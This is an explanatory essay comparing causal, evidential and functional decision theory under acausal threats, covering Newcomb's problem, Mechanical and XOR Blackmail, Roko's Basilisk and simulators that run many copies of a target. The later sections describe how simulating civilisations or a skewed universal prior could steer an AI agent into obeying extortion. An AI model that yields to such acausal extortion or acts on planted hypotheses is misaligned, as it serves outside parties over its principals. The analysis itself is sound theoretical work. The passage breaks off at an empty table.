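# Causal and Functional Decision Theory Under Acausal Threats

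## Two decision theories and what an acausal threat is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Its two established versions are causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should pick the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), under which it should pick the act that would be the best news about the world. According to a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. All three lead to the same act in most everyday choices, but they can lead to different acts when somebody has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction.

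An acausal threat is a case of that sort. One party, the threatener, works out what another party, the target, would do under threat, and the target works out how the threatener would respond. The threat operates through this reasoning, without contact between the parties. The threatener may live in the target's future, or too far away for any signal to arrive. Most writing on such threats comes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked online forums about reasoning and AI, where the usual example of an agent is a computer program that others can read or copy.

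### How each theory evaluates an act

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that gave FDT its name, write all three theories as versions of one rule. For each available act *a*, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability if she does *a*, adds up the results, and takes the act with the highest total:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) · U(*o*)

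*x* stands for what the agent has observed, *o* for an outcome and U for that outcome's value to her. The hooked arrow means "if", but its exact meaning differs between the theories.

An evidential decision theorist reads the probability of an outcome given an act as an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the news that she performed the act. A causal decision theorist imagines changing the act and whatever the change would affect, while holding everything else fixed. The two readings can differ even in a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Learning that one took the $1 would suggest a good reason for it, perhaps that a stranger nearby buys $1 bills for $1,000, whereas changing the act to taking the $1 would simply leave one $99 poorer. A functional decision theorist also imagines a change, but to the output of her decision procedure,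 so everything that depends on that output changes too, including another person's prediction of it.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. Her prediction is already made when the agent chooses between taking B alone and taking both boxes.

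For the evidential decision theorist, taking B alone gives a 99% chance of a full box, for an expected value of $990,000. Taking both gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. The causal decision theorist starts from some probability *p* that B is full. Nothing she does now can change *p*, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking B alone, whatever *p* is.

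| Theory | Chance that B is full if she takes B alone | Chance if she takes both | Value of B alone | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | *p* | *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| FDT | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares give the evidential value of taking one box as $999,000, apparently by mistake, since their own probabilities give $990,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher value for an EDT or FDT agent whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

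A predictor who knows her subjects will leave box B empty for causal decision theorists, who typically get $1,000. Defenders of CDT accept this but deny that it counts against them. They argue that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that someone who faces an empty box B does best to take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predicted act, regardless of how people reason, and that anyone can choose that act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, identifies the premise of their case, that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. A two-boxer can accept every figure in the table and still reject that premise, so the arithmetic cannot settle the dispute. The same disagreement arises whenever a threatener treats people according to what they would do.

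### Two runs of one computation

EDT and FDT agents get the same numbers in Newcomb's problem for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, yet they cannot differ unless one calculator has malfunctioned. They call this *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function's output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which states the theory in a philosophy journal, describes the results as identical "for logical rather than causal reasons". If the predictor's model is a little inaccurate, the dependence weakens in proportion but does not vanish.

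Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. Two calculators may both happen to be pink, but painting one green would not change the other's color. The smoking lesion problem tests how decision theories treat such correlations. In its imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading of EDT, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion contains no model of the agent and computes nothing about her choice, so FDT gives no more reason than CDT to think that the lesion depends on what she decides.

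A drawback of FDT is that its user has to ask what would follow if a function gave an output that it does not give, which is similar to asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. She also needs a model of which things depend on which outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she has this model, and they call the lack of a method for constructing it perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

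The problem arises when two procedures are similar but not identical. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT agents defect, since defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. FDT agents who know that they reason identically cooperate. The forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that when agents' algorithms merely resemble each other, as they do between realistic agents, the version of FDT that works by imagined intervention no longer guarantees cooperation. A threatener's model of its target will often be a similar approximation. What an FDT agent should do about the threat depends on whether that approximation counts as a run of her own procedure, and nobody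 has a general test for that.

### FDT and updateless decision theory

Many discussions of acausal threats refer to updateless decision theory (UDT), the older theory, where others would refer to FDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program S, which receives a string X of all its memories and sense data and must return a string Y. Choosing Y fixes what happens wherever S, or a logically equivalent program, runs on X as part of a larger program. The agent treats the physical universe as one such larger program, or as a set of candidate programs if it is unsure which universe it lives in, and returns the Y that leads to the outcome it most prefers across the whole set.

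The UDT agent never explicitly revises its probabilities in light of what it has seen. Dai illustrates the consequence with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent who sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. The UDT agent pays because it chooses a *policy*, a rule that gives an act for every situation it might face. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the predictor is perfect (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines UDT as choosing the best policy, or mapping from observations to actions, across all possible histories of the world, weighted by probability.

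FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it shares much of this. When an FDT agent observes something, she takes herself to be choosing her procedure's output *on that observation*, wherever the procedure runs, and she still considers the possibilities in which she would have observed something else. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and she can see the million in B, she still leaves the $1,000 behind, because the predictor filled B based on what she would do on seeing it full. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which is even closer to UDT. "Functional" refers to what the agent treats herself as controlling, and "updateless" refers to the point of view from which she judges. One could accept the first idea without the second, but most writers on acausal threats accept both and use the names interchangeably.

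### The parts of an acausal threat

LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes a trade between two agents who cannot interact. Each predicts what the other wants and provides it, because it expects the other to do the same only on that condition. An acausal threat uses a penalty instead of a benefit.

Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, an article on a 2010 thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, illustrates acausal influence with an example involving Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, an algorithm that will run later. Bob does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows Bob's source code, so she knows how he will behave before he exists. If she is certain that he will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to leave the money. Her gift affects Bob by ordinary causation, but his influence on her is acausal and works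 entirely through her knowledge of his code.

An acausal threat therefore has three requirements. First, the threatener must model the target well enough to tell whether a penalty would change the target's choice. If Bob had no idea how Alice reasons, he could not expect a penalty to achieve anything. Second, the target must model the threatener well enough to foresee the penalty, since Alice would otherwise not know what Bob plans. The forum question *Is acausal extortion possible?* includes this requirement in its definition, which says that the negative incentive works when the target models the threatener. Third, the penalty must be one that the threatener really would impose after one choice and not after another, because a penalty that fell on Alice whatever she did would give her no reason to change her choice.

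The conditional penalty is hard to make credible. By the time Bob runs, Alice has already decided, and punishing her would use up resources without changing what she did. A Bob who follows CDT would therefore not punish her, and Alice could see this in his code. The Alignment Forum article concludes that a CDT Bob cannot blackmail her. A Bob who follows UDT can regard Alice's mental model of him as a second run of his own procedure, so he may have a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes. The threatener's decision theory thus matters as much as the target's. The quality of the models matters as well. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for readers frightened by the subject, argues that a person who vaguely imagines some future AI is not simulating it in nearly the detail that a specific, conditional deal would require.

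Ordinary blackmail has the same structure. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes it as a situation in which the blackmailer's decision leaves the target with two options, both worse for her than if the blackmailer had done nothing, and one of them better for the blackmailer. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) classifies a threat as coercive if the threatened act would not have occurred had threats been impossible. Bob's threat is coercive by this test, since he has no use for the penalty except as leverage.

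Acausal threats differ from ordinary ones in how they reach the target. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* treats a spoken threat as a game move that changes the conditions under which the other player decides. An ordinary blackmailer makes that move by sending a letter, and he can also build a reputation for carrying out his threats. An acausal threatener cannot send a letter, and according to LessWrong, parties who are truly separated cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. The target has to infer from her own reasoning that a threat exists. Some cases are mixed, such as a blackmailer who sends a real letter but chooses recipients by predicting who will pay.

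### Not knowing which observer one is

A threatener with enough computing power might model the target by simulating it in full, including everything it sees and remembers. The original and the simulated copy would then have the same experiences, so the target could not tell by looking around which one it is. This is self-locating uncertainty, in which an agent may know everything that the world contains and still not know which of several indistinguishable observers it is. With one original and one copy, and no reason to favour either, each possibility gets a probability of one half. With nine copies, the probability of being the original falls to one in ten. These probabilities, and any threat that relies on large numbers of copies, depend on counting every observer equally, a rule that is open to dispute.

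This doubt can change what a causal decision theorist does. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs a single simulation of the agent, and that the agent, whichever of the two she is, cares about the money the original takes home. If she is the simulation, her choice causes box B to be full or empty. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 with probability one half and forgoes $1,000 with probability one half, an expected gain of $499,500, so the CDT agent takes one box. An FDT agent takes one box even without the doubt, because she already counts the two choices as one output.

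### The universal prior

How seriously a target should take the idea that it is a copy depends on its *priors*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is an idealised way to assign a prior to every hypothesis that a computer could express. It represents the agent's observations as a string of zeros and ones. Each program that could print such a string is a hypothesis, and its weight is two to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. As observations arrive, the agent eliminates the programs whose output doesn't match them and predicts the next observation from the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights.

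Suppose two programs, one 100 bits long and the other 110, have both printed everything the agent has seen so far. The shorter has 2¹⁰ times the weight of the longer, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour. If the shorter predicts that the next digit is 0, the longer predicts 1, and no other programs remain, the agent expects a 0 with a probability of about 99.9%. If a 1 appears, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer gets all the weight. But until the two disagree, no data changes the odds between them. A program can match the truth for a million observations and depart from it at one chosen moment, and the earlier evidence will not count against it. Some authors argue that simulated civilisations could exploit this to steer the prior's predictions.

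No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever print the right string. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the language can alter them by a bounded number of bits. This difference is negligible in the long run but can easily erase a 10-bit lead.

An agent needs a prior before it can apply a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their three agents only on problems that the agents' beliefs describe correctly, because an agent who thinks she is playing checkers when she is playing chess reveals little about her skill at deciding. An acausal threatener, however, may also influence the target's beliefs. Suppose a target is 90% confident that it is a simulated copy and that refusal will bring a penalty. CDT and FDT can disagree about what it should do given that belief. Whether it should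 trust the prior that produced the 90% is a separate question, which becomes pressing if whoever profits from its compliance also helped shape the hypotheses behind the figure. The target might try to remove such hypotheses from its prior, or it might leave the prior alone and decline to act on predictions that somebody may have planted. Switching from CDT to FDT would not settle which to do, since both calculations start from the 90%.

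## A blackmailer who predicts whether the target will pay

Yudkowsky and Soares study a problem called Mechanical Blackmail, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a computer program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it automatically sends the target a letter, and only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She does not want to ruin herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter. Her predictions are perfect.

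The blackmailer has no further decision to make once the program is running, so the target cannot hope that she will relent. Alice could hope for that from Bob, because he had nothing to gain from punishing her afterwards.

### The choice after the letter arrives

A CDT agent who has received the letter treats the prediction and the running program as settled, because nothing she does now can change them. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so she pays. An EDT agent also pays, because she already knows that the letter has come, and her choice is evidence only about whether the information will get out. The blackmailer can work through this reasoning in advance, so she can safely send the letter to both agents.

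If a CDT agent learned of the blackmailer before the prediction, she would want to make a binding commitment to refuse. The commitment would cause the blackmailer to predict a refusal, so it would be worth up to $1,000 to her. After the prediction, a commitment can no longer prevent the letter, so she has no reason to make one.

An FDT agent who receives the letter refuses to pay. She considers what would happen under each output her decision procedure could give on receiving it. The blackmailer's model of her runs the same procedure on the same input, so the blackmailer foresees her response. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer doesn't start the program and she loses nothing.

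She makes this comparison after the letter has arrived, yet in the better of the two worlds she considers, it never came. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that she may seem to be ignoring information, but her reason is the same one that makes her leave the $1,000 when she can see the million in box B. A perfect predictor never sends the letter to a target who would refuse, so she never has to suffer the consequences of refusing. The theories conflict in practice only if the blackmailer can make mistakes.

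### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that the target will pay. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter every time and loses $1,000. An agent with a policy of refusing gets it 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $900. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after the letter has come and she knows that the blackmailer misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

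A blackmailer might also misjudge people who would pay. Suppose she predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability *a*. A refuser then gets the letter with probability 1 − *a* and has an expected loss of $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*). A payer gets it with probability *a* and has an expected loss of $1,000 × *a*. Refusing is the better policy only if *a* is greater than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

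| Accuracy | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $900 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $990 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $999 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $999.90 |
| 100% | $0 | $1,000 |

A predictor who is right 99% of the time is more than accurate enough to make an FDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but not nearly accurate enough to make her refuse this blackmail, because a refuser risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Whatever kind of mistakes the blackmailer makes, refusing is the better policy only if a payer is more than 1,000 times as likely as a refuser to get the letter. If the penalty were $100,000 and the demand $99,000, an accuracy just above 50% would be enough. If the blackmailer sent letters without regard to anyone's policy, even an FDT agent would pay.

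The blackmailer also loses $1,000,000 whenever a target refuses, so a letter is profitable for her only if the odds that its recipient will pay are better than 1,000 to 1. If half of her potential targets are payers, she again needs an accuracy above 99.9%. But if 99% of them are payers, an accuracy of about 91% is enough. At that accuracy, a refuser can expect to lose $90,000 and a payer $910, so an FDT agent pays. A blackmailer with mediocre judgement can therefore make money in a population of payers, where a lone refuser would only increase their own expected loss.

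### A letter about termites

CDT agents do not lose to every blackmailer. In XOR ("exclusive or") Blackmail, which also comes from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving it, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

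An EDT agent pays. Given that the letter has come, paying would be conclusive evidence that the house is sound, and refusing that it has termites, so she prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses, because her payment cannot remove termites or keep them out. An FDT agent also refuses, because her decision affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether the house has termites.

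Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of termites is 1%.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000 | No letter, agent loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, agent loses nothing | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Paying and refusing carry the same expected loss of $10,000 from termites, but the payer also hands over $1,000 in the 99% of cases where her house is sound. A payer receives the letter only when her house is sound, and a refuser receives it only when her house has termites. The predictor has no power over the termites, so she makes no real threat. She profits because the EDT agent chooses acts for what they indicate about the world.

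Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT, partly because the "tickle defence", a standard defence of EDT, does not work here. According to this defence, an agent who feels the urge to smoke already has the evidence that smoking would give her, so she can smoke without getting any further bad news. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in XOR Blackmail, an EDT agent pays even if she fully understands her own motives and knows that she is going to pay.

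CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. Suppose we ask a refuser with termites what would have happened if she had paid. An FDT agent would say that the letter would not have come, but she would still have termites. A CDT agent would say that she would still have the letter and the termites, and would be $1,000 poorer. The CDT agent is imagining a case in which the predictor is wrong, although the problem stipulates that the predictor is never wrong. This doesn't change her choice here, since refusing is best either way. In Mechanical Blackmail, the same way of imagining alternatives leads the CDT agent to pay.

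### Losing money without a threat

A predictor can also take money from CDT agents without threatening them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe the prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer cannot randomise in a way the seller cannot foresee.

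Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. She pays $1 for it and so loses 25 cents on average, while walking away costs nothing. An EDT buyer walks away, and so does an FDT buyer if the seller's prediction depends on her decision procedure.

A CDT buyer reasons that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. The first box then contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. By her calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50 and buying it gains her at least 50 cents. Once she has chosen it, she can infer from her choice that it is probably empty.

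Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the example so that the buyer is sure to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. She expects to buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents, although refusing both offers would have cost her nothing.

The seller needs only a small advantage over guessing, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. Suppose she predicts which box the buyer will take with 55% accuracy and offers a prize of $2.10. The CDT buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, while the seller pays out 94.5 cents on average for every dollar she takes in. People are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than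 it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

Tossing a coin would defeat the original scheme, but a CDT buyer never strictly prefers to toss one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who empties both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin, which gives a CDT buyer a causal reason not to randomise.

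A defender of CDT will find these cases harder to explain away than Mechanical Blackmail. A CDT agent who pays the blackmailer can say she made the best of a bad situation, but the buyer was in no trouble until she bought the box, and she could have left with all her money. Her loss also gives other people a reason to put her in this position.

### Whether it is too late to refuse

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who has received the letter should clearly pay. In his version, paying $1 averts ruin, and the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The agent is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter future blackmailers. An FDT agent refuses because agents who refuse seldom receive such letters, but Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who already has one. "Not being blackmailed isn't on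 the table", he writes. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

In 2022 a commenter called James objected that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but said his example needs only one possible case where she is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. Both points hold, but the example requires a far better predictor than "reliable" might suggest. With ruin valued at $1,000,000 and a demand of $1, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases.

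William MacAskill (2019) presents a higher-stakes case called Bomb in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her choices again.

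CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box, bomb included, because agents who take that box almost always find it empty and save $100. This policy is a good bet for anyone who values her life at less than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent is not betting, because she can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

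Abram Demski, who defends FDT and UDT, answered MacAskill in the comments. He compares MacAskill's complaint to a gambler calling a bet irrational after losing it at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. For Demski, a decision problem includes the process that puts agents into it, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the probabilities that describe this process. MacAskill replies that someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has since tasted both and found the opposite, should obviously choose hummus, whatever her prior favoured. Demski agrees, because the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" already has the highest expected value under the prior. Learning one's tastes does not change what anyone predicted, so updating and planning ahead give the same answer. They give different answers in Bomb and Mechanical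 Blackmail because the agent's response to the evidence affects how likely she is to see it.

Whether FDT agents end up better off depends on which cases we compare. Schwarz points out that among people who have the letter, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better when we also count the people who never get one. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. Schwarz replies that a defender of CDT would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box.

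Schwarz also thinks that an agent can deter blackmailers without FDT. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. In Mechanical Blackmail, she would have to value ruining the blackmailer at more than $999,000. James objected that this fixes a fault in the agent's strategy by changing her goals. It also doesn't help an agent who cares only about her own losses.

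MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to characters. Paying can then be the right act once the letter has arrived, even if the right kind of person to be is one who refuses. Demski replies that CDT agents who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT. MacAskill can accept this because he thinks a good disposition may produce a bad act. The argument has continued on LessWrong, where a post from August 2025 attributed many critiques of FDT to confusion about Newcomb-like problems, and another from July 2026 proposed reframing the forum's decision theories as "commitment theory".

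The two approaches still differ in practice when the blackmailer makes the prediction before the agent can commit to refusing. A CDT agent has a reason to become a refuser only if this will cause a blackmailer to act differently. If the blackmailer modelled her before she had heard of the problem, it is too late for her to influence the prediction. An FDT agent will refuse even if she hasn't committed in advance.

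### Whether the blackmailer runs the target's procedure

The case for refusing depends on the idea that the blackmailer's model computes the same function as the target. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays the same digits as an ordinary one but shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then outputs its negative, but if people there read the sign the other way round, both calculators perform the same calculation in different notations. In MacAskill's view, which function the calculator computes depends only on how people interpret its symbols, so an FDT agent's choice would depend on something arbitrary.

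One possible answer is that notation does not matter as long as a fixed rule translates one machine's outputs into the other's. But if any translation is allowed, too many things count as running the same procedure. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under a suitable translation. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision.

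In Schwarz's own case, Procreation, FDT appears to make an agent take too much into account. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have been born, so according to Schwarz an FDT agent in his place has children and is miserable. James replied that the father's own existence did not depend on his choice in the same way, so the two decisions cannot match. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that they do, and asked for a proper application of FDT to the case. FDT's defenders cannot easily provide that without a general account of what depends on a procedure's output.

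A predictor may also succeed without running anything like the target's procedure. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem, that the English tend to take two, and that the predictor goes by nationality. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction is then merely correlated with the agent's choice, so an FDT agent would take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. A blackmailer could likewise choose her targets by nationality, or by whether they had paid before. An FDT agent who received her letter would then have no reason to refuse to pay.

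MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between mere correlation and prediction. One could gradually complicate a simple physical cause until it amounted to a predictor, and at some point a tiny change would reverse what an FDT agent should do. Demski replies that this can happen in any theory of expected value, since a tiny change can make one option worth slightly more than another. He is more willing to concede the nationality case. He suggests that perhaps an FDT agent should take both boxes in that case, or perhaps the correlation has a cause that involves her reasoning. For example, if a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children, a Scot who read it might treat her choice as linked to theirs, though the link may be too weak to change the prediction.

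Demski agrees that FDT faces a big challenge because it lacks an account of when two systems run the same algorithm. He thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems are conscious, if consciousness is a matter of computation. He adds that UDT can handle many of the disputed cases without such an account, as long as we can draw the problem as a tree of chance events and choices by a single agent.

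The accuracy threshold for Mechanical Blackmail comes from comparing policies in such a tree, with the rates at which the letter reaches payers and refusers taken as given. A real target would have to estimate those rates and work out whether they depend on her decision. If the blackmailer bases her prediction on nationality, nearly all her past letters may have gone to people who pay. But deciding to refuse does not change the target's nationality, so the letter is just as likely to come, and if it does, refusing costs her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

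## Simulators who run many copies of the target

Mechanical Blackmail involves a real letter, which simulators in a distant universe cannot send. Cole Wyeth and a commenter argued about whether a CDT agent still has anything to fear from such simulators, given that she ignores non-causal influence. Their exchange appears under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), a LessWrong post about Paul Christiano's argument that civilisations running simulations could manipulate an agent who uses the universal prior.

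The commenter worried that such an agent would accept bad acausal deals from civilisations whose universes her prior gives too much weight. Wyeth replied that the danger is smaller for a CDT agent. He thinks she will only "pay rent" to the universe she believes she is in, and that experience should correct her if her prior favours the wrong one. The commenter called the idea that CDT agents don't make acausal trades "an enormous misconception by decision theorists". Others can influence CDT agents acausally, even though CDT agents don't try to do the same.

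The commenter imagines a CDT agent whose brain can accurately simulate alien civilisations. She discovers that the typical civilisation provably promises to run trillions of simulations of her and to reward the simulated copies immensely if they do what it wants. If she concludes that 99.9% of her copies are in such simulations, she should think that she probably is too, and that obeying would cause her to be rewarded. CDT then recommends that she obey.

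Wyeth objected that believing one may be in a simulation is not the same as making an acausal trade. The commenter answered that for CDT agents it is the only kind of acausal trade, because another party can change their incentives only by simulating them. This part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as an acausal trade. The agent obeys for an ordinary causal reason, since obeying brings a reward if she is a copy. But the original cannot tell that she isn't a copy, so she also obeys and gets no reward.

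### One original and 999 copies

Suppose simulators run 999 copies of a target for each original. A copy suffers a penalty of 10 if it disobeys and loses nothing if it obeys. The original loses 5,000 if she obeys, perhaps because she has to hand over resources, and nothing if she disobeys, because the simulators cannot reach her.

A CDT agent who gives all 1,000 observers equal weight is 99.9% confident that she is a copy. Her expected loss is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 if she disobeys and 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 if she obeys, so she obeys. The simulators could get the same result with only 501 copies, because 501 losses of 10 add up to more than 5,000. Her decision depends on the size of the losses as well as on how likely she is to be a copy. If the original would lose 10,000 by obeying, the agent would refuse, even though she would be just as confident that she is a copy, because her expected loss from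 obeying would rise to 10.

An FDT agent treats all 1,000 choices as one output. If she counts her copies' losses as her own, her choice depends on why the simulators run the copies.

| Policy | Total loss if simulators run the copies whatever her policy | Total loss if they run copies only of targets they predict will obey |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refuse | 9,990 | 0 |

If the simulators run the copies regardless of the FDT agent's policy, she obeys, as the CDT agent does. If they copy only people who would obey, she refuses for the same reason she refuses to pay the blackmailer, so they never copy her.

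A CDT agent who faces selective simulators could settle on either obeying or refusing. Suppose they predict her choice by studying her code, without running it. If she expects to obey, she infers that the copies exist and that she is probably one of them, so obeying is best. If she expects to refuse, she infers that there are no copies and that she is the original, so refusing is best. Decision theorists call a policy *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. Both policies are ratifiable here, although obeying costs 5,000 and refusing costs nothing.

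Whether the threat works also depends on what the target cares about. An agent who cares only about the original's losses refuses under either theory, even if she thinks she is probably a copy, because a copy's penalty doesn't matter to her. The simulators need a target who cares about her own losses, whether she is the original or a copy, or about the losses of all her copies.

An FDT agent still has to judge which kind of simulator she faces, and a mistaken prior could mislead her. The commenter thinks that simulators could exploit either theory if the target's prior overrates their universe by a few orders of magnitude. They could offer a UDT agent an acausal trade that she would overvalue. They could run so many simulations of a CDT agent that she would overestimate the probability of being in one.

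### An agent who is unsure that the simulators exist

So far the target has been certain that the simulators exist. If she instead gives their existence a probability *q*, her choice depends on how she divides her credence among the observers she might be. The two main approaches take their names from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and at the second awakening she doesn't remember the first. *Halfers* think that when she wakes, she should still give heads a probability of one half. *Thirders* think she should give it one third, because only one in three of the expected awakenings follows heads.

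In the example, a halfer keeps the probability that the simulators exist at *q* and divides it equally among the 1,000 observers. A thirder weights each observer by the expected number of times it occurs, so a world with 1,000 observers gets 1,000 times the weight it would get with one. A CDT thirder obeys if 9,990 × *q* is greater than 5,000, which means *q* is above 50.05%. Obeying becomes the better policy at the same threshold for someone who chooses in advance and counts every copy's losses.

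A CDT halfer is much harder to persuade. She obeys only if *q* is above 99.9%. Even if she is 99% sure that the simulators exist, she has about a 1.1% chance of being the original, so obeying has an expected loss of about 55, against about 10 for refusing. If the simulators ran a trillion copies, the thirder would obey if she thought the chance that they existed was more than one in two billion, but the halfer would still need to be about 99.8% sure.

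EDT agents also treat their choice as evidence about what every copy does. If they count all their copies' losses, they obey when *q* is above the following levels.

| Theory | Thirder | Halfer |
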